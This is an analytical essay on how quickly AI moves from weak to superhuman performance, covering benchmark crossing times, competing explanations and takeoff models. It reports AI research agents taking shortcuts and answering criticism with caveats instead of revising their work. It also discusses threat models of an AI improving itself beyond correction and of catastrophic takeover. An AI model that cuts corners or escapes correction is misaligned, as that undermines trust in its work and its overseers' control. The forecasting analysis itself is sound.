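Some forecasters have combined tests to estimate when AI passes humans in general ability. Epoch's "Rosetta Stone" method uses many models' scores on many tests to place the models' ability and the tests' difficulty on one scale. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* adds people to that scale. In technical and scientific subjects, AI passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in their own field in 2025. The forecast for passing top performers is October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. If that proves right, AI will have taken about five years to go from average to best human performance.

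The main analysis leaves out 8 of the 38 tests because what is hard for people in them differs too much from what is hard for AI systems. Some of these 8 were designed to be easy for people and hard for machines. Dropping tests that don't fit a single scale is reasonable, but AI is likely to be furthest behind on them, so the five-year figure applies only to subjects that suit AI.

*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) measures AI on several separate scales. On scientific knowledge and reasoning, AI has passed every group of people, though this may reflect recall more than the ability to do science. On fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar puzzles), it has probably passed average humans but is still behind experts, and a straight-line trend would take it past the top groups in 2027 and 2028. On tasks that require acting over many steps, it was only reaching the level of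 skilled generalists in the summer of 2026.

### The crossing times side by side

The table gives the dates with the marks they depend on. The MATH row is for the school competition problems.

| Task | Lower mark | Upper mark | Dates | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | Beginner, probably | About level with the world champion | 1956–1994 | 38 |
| Chess | Beginner | Rating above the best human's | 1957–2006 | 49 |
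| Go | Beginner | Win over the top-ranked player | Before 1987–2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | New player | Win over a strong professional | 1998–2018 | 20, best human not reached |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below the average specialist | Level with eight specialists | 1996–2016 | 20, top of the range only |
| *Jeopardy!* | Weaker champions | One of the best champions | About 2008–2011 | 2–3, top of the range only |
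| ImageNet | Median of five untrained people | Better of two trained people | 2012–2015 | 3 |
| MATH | One doctoral student | One Olympiad gold medallist | 2022–2024 | About 2 |
| Programming contests | Middle of the field | Above the best contestants | 2022–2025 or 2026 | About 4 |
| Technical and scientific tests | Average human | Top performers | 2022–2027 (forecast) | About 5 |

The recent rows show much shorter times than the old ones, but they also tend to start at a higher level of skill. A chess beginner is far weaker at chess than a mid-ranked contestant in a programming contest is at programming, because everyone who enters can already program. If we started chess at 1631 points instead of 800, its crossing would shrink by more than half but still take 21 years, so the different starting points explain only part of the contrast.

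### Tests and real work

Nearly every task in the table is either a game with a winner or a problem whose answers a machine can check. This makes a crossing measurable and may also make it faster. Developers train models by rewarding right answers, which works well when a computer can check them at once. It works much less well for choosing a research topic, where it may take years to learn whether the choice was right. Crossings are therefore likely to take longer in this kind of work than in contests.

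OpenAI's records of its own research give some idea of the difference. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the company's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026, and 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks. So on this work they succeeded half the time only at tasks shorter than about four hours, whereas METR's tests had given a model from early in the year a horizon of at least 16 hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a model's training, but at only 25% of jobs writing code to run finished models for users.

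Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that forecasts based on METR's horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. He blames the use of tests that a machine can mark, which favour tidy tasks. He's probably right that the forecasts overstate practical ability. It's less certain that the gap is growing, because OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed the tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If staff hand over harder tasks each month, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

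Many of the latest results also come from companies that profit from them. Outsiders can check a contest score or a formal proof, but usually not a success rate on a company's internal work. Even independent reviewers depend on what a company lets them publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also warned that the index behind its estimate covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

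### Whether crossings have become shorter

The table alone can't show whether crossings have become faster, because a recent crossing can appear as complete only if it was short. Suppose that, in every period, machines take 3 years to cross the human range on half of all tasks and 30 years on the other half. By 2026, every crossing that began in 1960 would be complete, and the average would be 16.5 years. Of the crossings that began in 2020, only the 3-year ones would be complete. Comparing the averages would suggest that crossings had become more than five times as fast, although their speed had not changed.

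We could count the tasks on which machines reach the best human level within, say, five years of entering the human range. They did so in programming contests and on the MATH problems, if we accept the marks in the table, but not in chess, draughts, Go or backgammon. All six are contests or puzzles with clear scoring, so the comparison is reasonably fair, and it suggests that the time machines take to cross the human range on such tasks has fallen from decades to a few years. ImageNet suggests that short crossings were possible before language models, at least on a narrow test.

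For other work the evidence is much weaker. Nobody has listed all the tasks on which AI first matched weak human performance around 2022, including those on which it then stopped improving. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI passed experts between 2023 and 2026 on a growing set of bounded and well-specified tasks, but that people keep decisive advantages in working reliably over long periods, handling truly new problems and learning from few examples. Handling objects is an older example of slow progress. AI Impacts had the impression that robots were in the slow, fumbling part of the human range, and quotes an estimate that in 20 years robotic grasping had covered less than 1% of the distance to human level.

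AI can also go from weak to best human performance quickly on each task but take much longer across all of them. Grace argued in 2015 that a combination of many narrow skills, each crossing the human range at a different time, wouldn't change much faster than the skills themselves. It could change much more slowly. If AI takes three years to cross the range on each of ten tasks, and reaches weak human performance on a new task every two years, it will take 21 years to get from weak at the first task to best at the last. A government that wants to know when AI could replace most experts would have to watch the late tasks, even if the early ones took only months.

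### Beating the best human by a wide margin

After passing the best human players, chess programs took about 14 more years to leave them far behind. Taking the ratings at face value, Rybka could expect about 57% of the points against Kasparov in 2006. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558 and could expect 98% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak.

Chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year within the human range and about 47 a year in the 14 years after they passed it. Their rate of improvement seems not to have changed much at the top of the human range, as we'd expect if reaching that level doesn't affect how hard a program is to improve.

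Go programs extended their lead over people much faster than chess programs did. In October 2017 a new version of AlphaGo won 89 of 100 games against the version that had defeated Ke Jie five months earlier. That is a lead of about 360 Elo points, which chess programs would have needed nearly eight years to gain. A lead over an older program may not carry over fully to games against people, but the new version was clearly much better than a program that could already beat the best human.

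On other tasks, the scoring leaves little or no room for a wide margin. In 2007, researchers showed how either side in draughts can always force a draw from the start, so even a perfect program isn't guaranteed to beat a careful opponent. An AI system with a perfect Olympiad score only ties with the best students, even if it could have solved much harder problems. In the 2026 IOI, the AI system beat the best student by 37 points, and the largest possible margin was 102. We would need harder tests to find out whether these systems are slightly better than the best humans or far beyond them, and people would score close to zero on such tests.

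## Why language models have spent years within the human range

Language models crossed the human range within a few years on some tests, but in 2026 they were still between weak and excellent human performance in much of the work that people do. Participants in the 2025 discussion of the scale diagram gave five explanations for why they had not yet passed the best people, and these imply different futures. If models lack good examples to learn from, a new source of examples might take them past the best people within months, whereas no single discovery is likely to do that if the human range is wide.

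### Learning by imitation

A language model starts training with random parameters and produces gibberish. After a few months of learning to predict text, it can write about as well as an ordinary person. One participant argued that this rise is quick because people have already written the examples. The internet has vast amounts of ordinary writing, but text that shows excellent thinking is scarce, and no text shows superhuman thinking. Models therefore reach roughly human level quickly and then improve slowly. Developers can also reward models for good answers, but the participant thought that this uses computing power less efficiently and produces narrower abilities. On this view, the later progress is slow because data is scarce, so it is poor evidence that weak and strong minds are far apart.

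Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected that the measurements show no slowdown. METR's time horizons grew smoothly while developers were rapidly scaling up training on text, through GPT-4, and have grown at least as fast since then. He granted that training on text might have brought smaller gains recently, but saw nothing that had clearly stalled.

The participant replied that METR's trend was the wrong thing to look at. In their view, a single training run takes a model from random output to human level with little more than computing power, whereas each advance beyond that needs new human research. Someone else suggested that the two agreed about the growth but were judging how sudden it was over different periods.

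The same rule can produce both rapid gains within a training run and slow gains from year to year. Suppose a model gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train it, and a 100-day run takes it to 70 points. By the end of the first day, the run has used 1% of its computing power, so the model is already at 50. The other 99 days add only 20 points. Gaining another 20 would require a run with a hundred times as much computing power, and developers who quadruple their runs every year would need more than three years to get there.

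So the reply answers Greenblatt, but any method with diminishing returns would produce the same pattern, even without human examples. Imitation is more useful for explaining why training on text ends inside the human range rather than far below or above it.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, may also have taken over as gains from imitation faded, keeping the overall trend smooth. *METR Time Horizons* suggests that if growth now depends on using more and more reinforcement learning, developers can probably keep that up for not much more than a year. A marked slowdown after that would fit the imitation explanation better than the record so far does.

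### AlphaGo Zero's 36 hours

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, shows how far a single training run can go without imitation. It learned Go from the rules alone. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the method. Given a position, a neural network rates each possible move and estimates who will win. A search then uses the network to explore the position with 1,600 simulations, and it usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The program plays both sides of each game this way. Training then adjusts the network so that its move ratings are closer to the search's results and it predicts the winner more accurately, which makes the next search stronger.

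AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. After three hours it was greedily capturing stones, much like a human beginner. After 19 hours it understood the basics of territory and influence, and after 36 it had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol. It therefore took about 33 hours to go from beginner to better than one of the best players in the world. Computer Go as a field had taken more than 30 years, about 8,000 times as long. The ratings during training came from games with less than half a second per move, but after 72 hours AlphaGo Zero also beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0 under the time limits of the match against Lee Sedol.

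The 33 hours measure one run of a finished method, while the 30 years also include the research that produced it. Crossing time is the longer figure, but the shorter one matters because if developers found an equally good method for general abilities, one run could take a system from weak to superhuman in days, leaving people hardly any time to react.

The same team also tested imitation by training a network of the same design to predict expert players' moves. The imitating network played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe their method as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

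A program that learns from people can still surpass them. AlphaGo Master combined human games with much the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, and it beat top professionals 60–0 online. Both programs could play millions of new games, and the rules of Go determined who won each one. Most other work has no such rules for judging whether a new idea is good. If the imitation explanation is right, models will leave the human range first where feedback is reliable and easy to get.

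A shortage of brilliant human examples to copy can't fully explain why machines can take years to cross the human range. Chess programs took decades to cross it, even though they relied mainly on searching through moves rather than copying human games.

### Knowledge in place of intelligence

A second participant in the 2025 discussion thought performance depends on both intelligence and knowledge, and that a lot of one can make up for a lack of the other. A model that has read most of the internet can answer a medical question that a clever person who has never studied medicine could not. If knowledge raises performance less than intelligence does, a system that mainly learns more facts and procedures will improve slowly. A small improvement in intelligence might still make a great difference, as the scale diagram suggests. The participant proposed measuring a model's lack of intelligence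 by how much data it needs to learn something.

By that measure, language models do badly. *Baby Scale* (2026) puts the language input of young children at 10 million to 100 million words, compared with 1 trillion to 10 trillion for many modern models, which is between ten thousand and a million times as much. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), children handle grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. Models that learn from 100 million words or fewer don't consistently reach human level on any of the grammar tests the paper reviews. The comparison isn't exact, because it sets people's judgements of sentences against the probabilities models assign to them, and researchers dispute whether the two are comparable.

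Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, looked at how this efficiency changes with experience. He used reports from the parents of 1,841 children, aged 8 to 36 months, about which words each child could say. In his model, every word is a bucket, and each time a child hears the word a drop falls in. The child learns the word when the bucket is full. An exponent κ describes whether later drops are bigger than earlier ones:

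odds that a child says a word ∝ (age)^κ

If κ is 1, all drops are the same size, and doubling a child's age doubles the odds. Frank's estimates of κ for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Even at 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,550. If a child had a 0.1% chance of saying a word at 12 months, the chance at 24 months would be about 60%, compared with 0.2% if κ were 1.

Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. The models' values of κ clustered around 1, so unlike growing children, they did not get more out of each new word as training continued.

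These results support the claim that models learn inefficiently, but part of the contrast has little to do with intelligence in adults. Children's memory and processing speed improve during those years, and parents' reports also reflect children's growing ability to talk. Frank's models were tiny by current standards. Much larger ones can sometimes learn a new word from a few examples in a prompt, but only after training on far more words than any child hears. And a child's brain starts with a structure that evolution has shaped, while a model's parameters start as random numbers.

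A critic in the 2025 discussion doubted that AI's inefficient use of data shows it lacks something basic. Researchers have rarely tried to make game-playing programs learn from few games, because the programs can easily generate more. By the critic's rough estimate, these programs are also about 100 times smaller than language models, which are 10 to 100 times smaller than human brains. Larger networks generally learn more from the same data.

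AlphaGo Zero raises a further difficulty, because it learned very inefficiently and still passed through the human range in a day and a half. It played 4.9 million games in three days. That is about 68,000 an hour, more than Lee Sedol is thought to have played in his life. Poor learning can therefore keep a system in the human range only where good data is scarce or slow to arrive, as in running a company. The knowledge explanation depends on the same shortage of data as the imitation explanation, but it implies that better learning from existing data would help as much as better data.

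### Uneven abilities

In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander considered whether machines seem to stay at human level for a long time because they are superhuman at some parts of a task and subhuman at others. Self-driving cars in 2017 had instant reflexes and never got lost, but they coped badly with ice or animals running into the road. Long after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, people could still exploit weaknesses in chess programs, and a person and a program working together could beat either alone.

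Alexander was sure that this happens, but he was surprised that such different abilities so often average out within the human range. A reader replied that we only hold contests between people and machines where both have a chance. Nobody holds one for compiling spreadsheets, which machines would win easily, or for charming voters, which they would lose. This explains part of the coincidence. The rest is less surprising if abilities improve at different times. Suppose a job has 20 equally important parts, and a machine masters two of them each year, going from useless to superhuman at each one overnight. Its average performance will be somewhere between useless and superhuman for most of a decade, although it never performs any single part at a human level.

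Language models fit this description better than self-driving cars did. The clearest divide is again between work a computer can check and work it can't. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gives reinforcement learning as the usual explanation for this divide.

In April 2026 Greenblatt described this divide in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering). He estimated that the best public models could succeed half the time at software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years, if the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. That is roughly 20 times their time horizon on METR's tasks, and he had expected only about 4 times. He also thought that models have poor judgement in many areas, and that their judgement is improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to carry out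 tasks.

Greenblatt adds that easy checking helps during the work as well as in training. An AI that writes tests for its program can keep fixing whatever fails, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. He tried this on two pieces of software that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years. The AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth of the work, though the code was low quality. On one AI research task where others had already found most of the improvements, it made as much progress as a person would in a few days to a little over a week. These are his own estimates, and others can't check them because he didn't disclose the tasks.

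A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* instead attributed the success on very long tasks to how easily they can be broken into pieces and handed to workers who know little about the whole project. Greenblatt's explanation, unlike the commenter's, would lead us to expect good results on a task that is easy to check but hard to divide, such as finding one long and original proof.

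### Good engineers with poor judgement

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an AI agent on work that no program can grade. They gave the agent, which ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives has changed. The agent had six days for each question, with $3,000 of credit for using the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing for the conference.

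They rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code that reproduced every result. Their first hypotheses also resembled the authors' initial ones, but the agents dropped them after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their credit for the model unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

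The agents also handled criticism badly. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand. Nearly all of those who discussed likely failures expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, which didn't happen. Most also expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't, and the agents did.

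Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software gave similar results, so the failures weren't limited to one model. The study had no human comparison group, and many trained researchers would also fail to write an acceptable paper in six days, so the rejections don't show that the agents are worse than weak human researchers. The better evidence that the agents' abilities are uneven is that, within the same project, they did competent engineering but made poor decisions about what to try.

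If models can recognise bad research better than they can produce good research, developers could use their reviews as a reward to train models on work that was previously too hard to check. But both papers in the study were bad, so it can't show whether the AI reviewers can tell good work from bad or would have rejected any paper.

### A wide range, or a different kind of mind

Another participant in the 2025 discussion thought the enormous variation in people's abilities was enough to explain the delay. This fits the slow progress of chess and Go programs, which didn't depend on internet text.

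But one system can cross a wide range quickly, as AlphaGo Zero did. A wide range also doesn't explain why models progress so unevenly. They went from weak to excellent at school mathematics in a few years, while their judgement in research lagged behind. A wider range for judgement could explain the lag, but only if its width were measured separately from the time models take to cross it.

The last explanation is that language models aren't yet the kind of mind the scale diagram was about, so their years in the human range are weak evidence about a truly general AI. The participant who proposed the imitation explanation also held this view, and expects such an AI to cross the range in a single training process that starts from nothing, reaches human level and keeps going, as AlphaGo Zero's did.

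The agents' failure to abandon bad approaches gives this view some support, since the ability to give up on a dead end seems to matter in almost any long project. But people also cling to bad research ideas. The failure could also come from training that rarely rewards changing direction, in which case developers might fix it without a new kind of AI.

### What would count against each explanation

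More than one of these explanations can be true. For example, imitation and easily checked rewards may be why abilities are uneven, and scarce data would slow an inefficient learner most where the human range is wide. But the explanations lead to different predictions about what happens next, and for each one, certain outcomes would show that it is wrong or at most a minor factor.

| Explanation | Expected next stage | What would refute it |
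|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | Models pass the best people wherever they get reliable feedback that doesn't depend on human examples, and improve slowly elsewhere | Models with plenty of such feedback stay in the human range just as long as models without it |
| Knowledge in place of intelligence | Slow gains continue until models learn efficiently, and then performance rises quickly | Models learn new work from as few examples as people need, but still take years to pass the best people |
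| Uneven abilities | The average stays within the human range until the weakest abilities catch up | Tests of the separate parts of a job show models at an ordinary human level on nearly all of them for years |
| A wide human range | Progress stays gradual all the way to the best human level | Small increases in effort take systems from weak to best human performance at many broad tasks |
| Not yet general minds | Language models keep some basic weakness, and a different kind of AI later crosses quickly | Language models gradually come to match the best people at everything, including long independent projects, without a basic change in design |

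So far, the difference between checkable and uncheckable work supports the explanations based on imitation and uneven abilities more than the one based on a uniformly wide human range. It doesn't show whether better learning or better feedback would do more to close the gap. To find out, researchers could give people and models the same unfamiliar job, with the same instructions and a fixed number of examples, and record how quickly each improves. The job would have to be new enough that the models couldn't have read about it.

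Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with newer models and more papers. The experiment would reveal more if first-year students and experienced researchers also spent six days on the same questions, and if graders didn't know who wrote each paper. Repeating this expanded version every few months would show when agents pass the students and how long they then take to pass the experienced researchers.

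## Whether progress speeds up near human level

AI agents might take years to get from the level of a student to that of an experienced researcher, then far surpass both within months. This would happen if something made progress much faster near human level. There might be a threshold in mind-space beyond which small improvements in design bring very large gains in ability. Progress could also speed up through research feedback, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI. Whether a threshold exists depends on which minds are possible, whereas the strength of the feedback depends on how much of the research AI can do and what the research needs besides thinking.

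### The slide, the edge and the fall

In September 2021 Yudkowsky debated AI risk online with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety, commented that the main crux seemed to be the topology of the space of cognitive systems and its implications for takeoff. Topology here roughly means which designs lead easily to much better ones. Tallinn understood Yudkowsky to believe that mind-space contains a "pit of generality", and that an AI that gets close enough to the edge is bound to keep improving, with catastrophic results.

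Yudkowsky thought this was very probably true of any AI that becomes capable enough, unless people have found a way to keep it correctable. He added that ability might also rise steeply before that point, just because developers make a system bigger or train it for longer. The two men agreed on separate terms for these stages. A "slide" is a stretch in which a method gets much better as developers scale it up, and Yudkowsky thought it could last months or perhaps a couple of years. The "edge" is the point past which an AI can go all the way to superintelligence. The "fall", despite its name, is the rise that follows, and he didn't expect it to take years.

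Yudkowsky was much less sure where the edge is, and was confident only that it is not very far above human level. He thought John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for the speed and range of his thinking, would very likely be past the edge if he could read his own source code, run some trains of thought very fast and test changes on copies of himself. People noticeably less clever might be past it too. An AI built from parts that are easy to test separately might even start to fall while it was still less clever than a human.

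The crossing time depends heavily on where the edge is. Suppose the human range runs from 50 to 100 points on some scale, and AI gains 10 points a year before the edge and 1,000 a year after it. If the edge is at 40, AI crosses the whole human range in 18 days. If it is at 80, the crossing takes three years and a week, nearly all of it below the edge. If it is at 120, the crossing takes five years, and the sudden rise comes only after AI has passed the best human. Yudkowsky's view in 2021 allowed for all three. Someone can therefore believe in the edge without expecting a fast crossing. The years that language models have spent among human levels of performance are evidence only against an edge near the bottom of the range.

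Tallinn largely accepted the chimp-to-human argument, but he was puzzled that evolution had stopped at the threshold of rapid progress instead of going further. He argued that evolution would have favoured a superintelligence that made many copies of itself. Yet people stayed at roughly the same level for something like 100,000 years while they slowly accumulated the knowledge needed to build new minds. If progress sped up much more sharply past the threshold, a few more mutations would have replaced most of that slow accumulation. That humans ended up so close to the threshold therefore limits how sharp the speed-up can be. He also noted that AI systems had already been past the threshold for years, which he took as further evidence that the speed-up isn't too sharp, though he warned that his reasoning had many confounders.

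Yudkowsky offered several answers. Natural selection may have stopped rewarding extra intelligence before humans became intelligent enough for further progress to be easy. People who do things like inventing science may capture too little of the value they create. Or the speedup may already be happening, since humans are about to build AI. The last answer concedes much of Tallinn's point, because a speedup that takes 100,000 years to get going isn't sharp in any useful sense.

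A better reply is that software, unlike people, can copy itself and edit its own code. An AI with the abilities of an ordinary human might therefore be past a threshold that the human hasn't reached. If so, Tallinn's limit applies to minds that improve through genes and culture, but is much weaker for programs.

Tallinn was also confused about the human range. He found the scale diagram compelling, but machines had taken decades to cross the range in board games, and von Neumann, who seemed far smarter than other people, had not taken over the world. Yudkowsky replied that the best argument for a relatively slow takeoff was that AlphaGo lost one of its games to Lee Sedol, but he didn't explain why. Presumably a program that passed quickly through the human range would be unlikely to play its most famous match while a human could still win a game.

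He also objected that if disaster struck suddenly, a believer in gradual progress could say afterwards that it had begun years earlier. This is a fair objection, but it applies equally to the claim that there is an edge. Unless someone says beforehand what an AI near the edge would be able to do, anyone can place the edge wherever progress turned out to speed up.

### When feedback runs away

Research feedback is easier to quantify. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers AI systems that could handle all of AI development, from choosing research questions to testing finished models. The hypothesis is that such systems would quickly produce better AI, which would produce still better AI, in a runaway loop.

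A simple model shows when the loop speeds up and when it slows down. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips. Its capability is the amount of research it can do on those chips, so if better software lets them run twice as many copies of an equally good AI researcher, capability has doubled. Each time the total research effort ever put into AI software doubles, capability doubles r times. If r is 2, doubling the total makes AI four times as capable, and if r is 0.5, the total has to quadruple for capability to double.

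For each doubling of capability, the total has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But the AI is now twice as capable, so it supplies effort twice as fast. Dividing the extra effort by the extra speed gives the change in time:

length of a doubling ÷ length of the previous one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

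| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| 1 | The same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.79 | 1.2 times as long | 5 years | 26 years |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 512 years | 1,023 years |

The dividing line is r = 1, much like k = 1 in Yudkowsky's comparison with uranium. When r is above 1, the AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder. However high r is, each doubling of the AI's capability takes at least half as long as the last, because doubling its capability only doubles the effort it supplies.

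Human level matters in this formula only because AI has to be about as good as human researchers before it can do all their work. People who develop AI are much better at research than most people, so on research tasks the feedback would reach full strength near the top of the human range. AI could therefore improve from weak to good human performance at an ordinary pace and speed up only after it had crossed most of that range.

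Before that, people still do part of the research, which limits the gain. If AI does a fraction f of the work in almost no time, the whole job goes 1/(1−f) times as fast, a rule called Amdahl's law. Automating half the work doubles the speed, while automating 90% multiplies it by ten and 99% by a hundred, so the last few percent matter far more than the first half. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses this rule and assumes that AI approaches full automation but never reaches it. The model took about 15 hours to build and write up, so its date is a rough guide at best.

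According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson and Houlden, who wrote about how quick and big a software intelligence explosion would be, estimate r mainly from how much more efficiently AI systems have come to achieve the same performance. If total research effort doubled twice while the computing power needed for a given test score halved three times, r would be 1.5. But r is hard to estimate this way because researchers also had more chips for their experiments each year. Some of the improvement may have come from the chips, in which case r for thinking alone would be lower.

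### What research needs besides thinking

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes chips as well as labour. Suppose progress depends equally on research labour and on computing power for experiments, and is proportional to the square root of each. A hundredfold increase in labour on the same chips then makes progress only ten times as fast. The feedback is also weaker, because each doubling of capability speeds research up by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 2. With an r of 2, this speedup exactly offsets the growing difficulty of research, so every doubling takes as long as the last. If progress depended on labour alone, the same r would produce an explosion, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

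Developers can partly avoid this limit. They might choose research that needs fewer experiments, or AI might choose more informative experiments. Developers can also buy more chips. But designing better chips and building factories take longer than changing a program, so gains from hardware would probably arrive later than gains from software.

Training also takes time. AIs that do research benefit from a better algorithm only once a developer has trained a model that uses it. If a training run lasts three months, the AI that designed the algorithm can't benefit before then, however quickly it came up with the idea. Developers could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the runs, but the new models would then be less capable than they could have been. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, left retraining out of its forecasting model until 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026),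 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the same group, reports that including it made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead suspects the forecasting model omits other steps of this kind, so in a quarter of his simulations he sets a minimum of six months for AI to get from full automation of coding to the level of the best experts.

Data could also hold research back. The AI Futures model assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Lifland guesses that modelling data separately would make the forecast slightly later, especially where developers can't rely on AI-generated text and problems.

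### Timing a takeoff by output or by tasks

Forecasters disagree about how long a takeoff will last partly because they time different things. Christiano's 2018 test uses world economic output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within one year, and over an eight-year period before it first doubles within two. The idea is that in a slow takeoff, AI would have a large effect on the world for several years before it had an overwhelming one.

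The *Takeoff speeds report*, which Tom Davidson published in 2023 for the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, restates Christiano's test as a ratio between each doubling time of the world economy and the next. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. From historical estimates, he calculates that the four doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios of 2 to 3, and that every later one had a ratio below 2. The only plausible case above 4 was around the start of agriculture, so a fast takeoff would be very unusual but perhaps not unprecedented. During an AI takeoff, Davidson expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, and gave more than a 20% chance to one above 8.

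An advantage of the test is that statisticians already measure output. But output may rise long after AI's abilities do, or hardly at all, if regulators keep AI out of hospitals or if builders still need cement. In Davidson's growth model, even unlimited thinking would raise output only about fourfold if the world's technology and physical equipment stayed the same. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that there would be no four-year doubling to observe, because he expected the economy to grow at an ordinary rate until a superintelligence killed everyone. AI could also cross the human range in a month and still have a slow takeoff by Christiano's test if companies took years to put it to use.

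Davidson preferred to measure the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weighted tasks by how much people earned from doing them in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year and that there are enough chips to replace everyone who does the task. This measures how AI spreads across tasks, so an AI at the 20% mark might be far better than any human at some tasks and useless at the rest.

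He then estimated the time from how much more "effective compute" the more capable AI would need for training and how fast effective compute would grow. Effective compute combines computing power with the quality of the software. He guessed that training would take about 10,000 times as much, although anything from ten times to 100 million times seemed plausible. If human investment alone raised effective compute about threefold a year, that increase would take eight years. A more detailed model that included more of the obstacles raised this to 12 years. Letting AI help with research and the rest of the economy cut it to five. When Davidson also allowed for uncertainty in his inputs, the median fell to about three years.

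Feedback therefore more than halved the estimate but didn't reduce it to days. Davidson's own best guess was also three years, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

He expected the next stage, from AI that matches human professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks to AI that greatly surpasses them, to take less than a year. Software was already doubling in efficiency about once a year, and he thought such AI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold. If each doubling stayed equally hard, ten times the effort would produce ten doublings in a year, making software about a thousand times as efficient. The same chips could then run a thousand times as many human-level workers, though these would not necessarily amount to a superintelligence. The estimate also assumes that doublings don't become much harder, which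 is the point at issue in the dispute about r.

Davidson's forecast is now mainly of historical interest. AI Futures Project reports that both computing power and algorithms improved faster than he assumed. With newer data, his model predicts human-level AI in the late 2020s or early 2030s instead of around 2040.

### A definition that depends on the human range

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario with much shorter times. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, summarizes it in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. In the scenario, coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially, and AI then passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

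The takeoff model behind the scenario consisted of a series of milestones. For each step from one milestone to the next, the forecasters estimated how long it would take if people did all the research, then how much AI would speed them up. They used an r of 2.77 at one point in the calculation and 1.56 at another, so each doubling of the speed-up took 0.64 or 0.78 times as long as the last. They now call their method of estimating r crude, because they worked backwards from their own guess about how long the first step would take.

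The model that replaced it in December 2025 focuses on "research taste", which means skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In this model, AI first automates coding, then matches the best human researcher's taste, and then improves itself without human help. In the median case, if only taste improved, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 0.79. The doublings got shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shortened at least as quickly as in the *AI 2027* model. More chips and better coding also speed up the later model's takeoff, so takeoff can be fast even where progress from taste alone would slow down.

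Most of the change in r came from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. AI Futures Project based that estimate on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various measures. This evidence about crossing times led it to forecast a slower takeoff.

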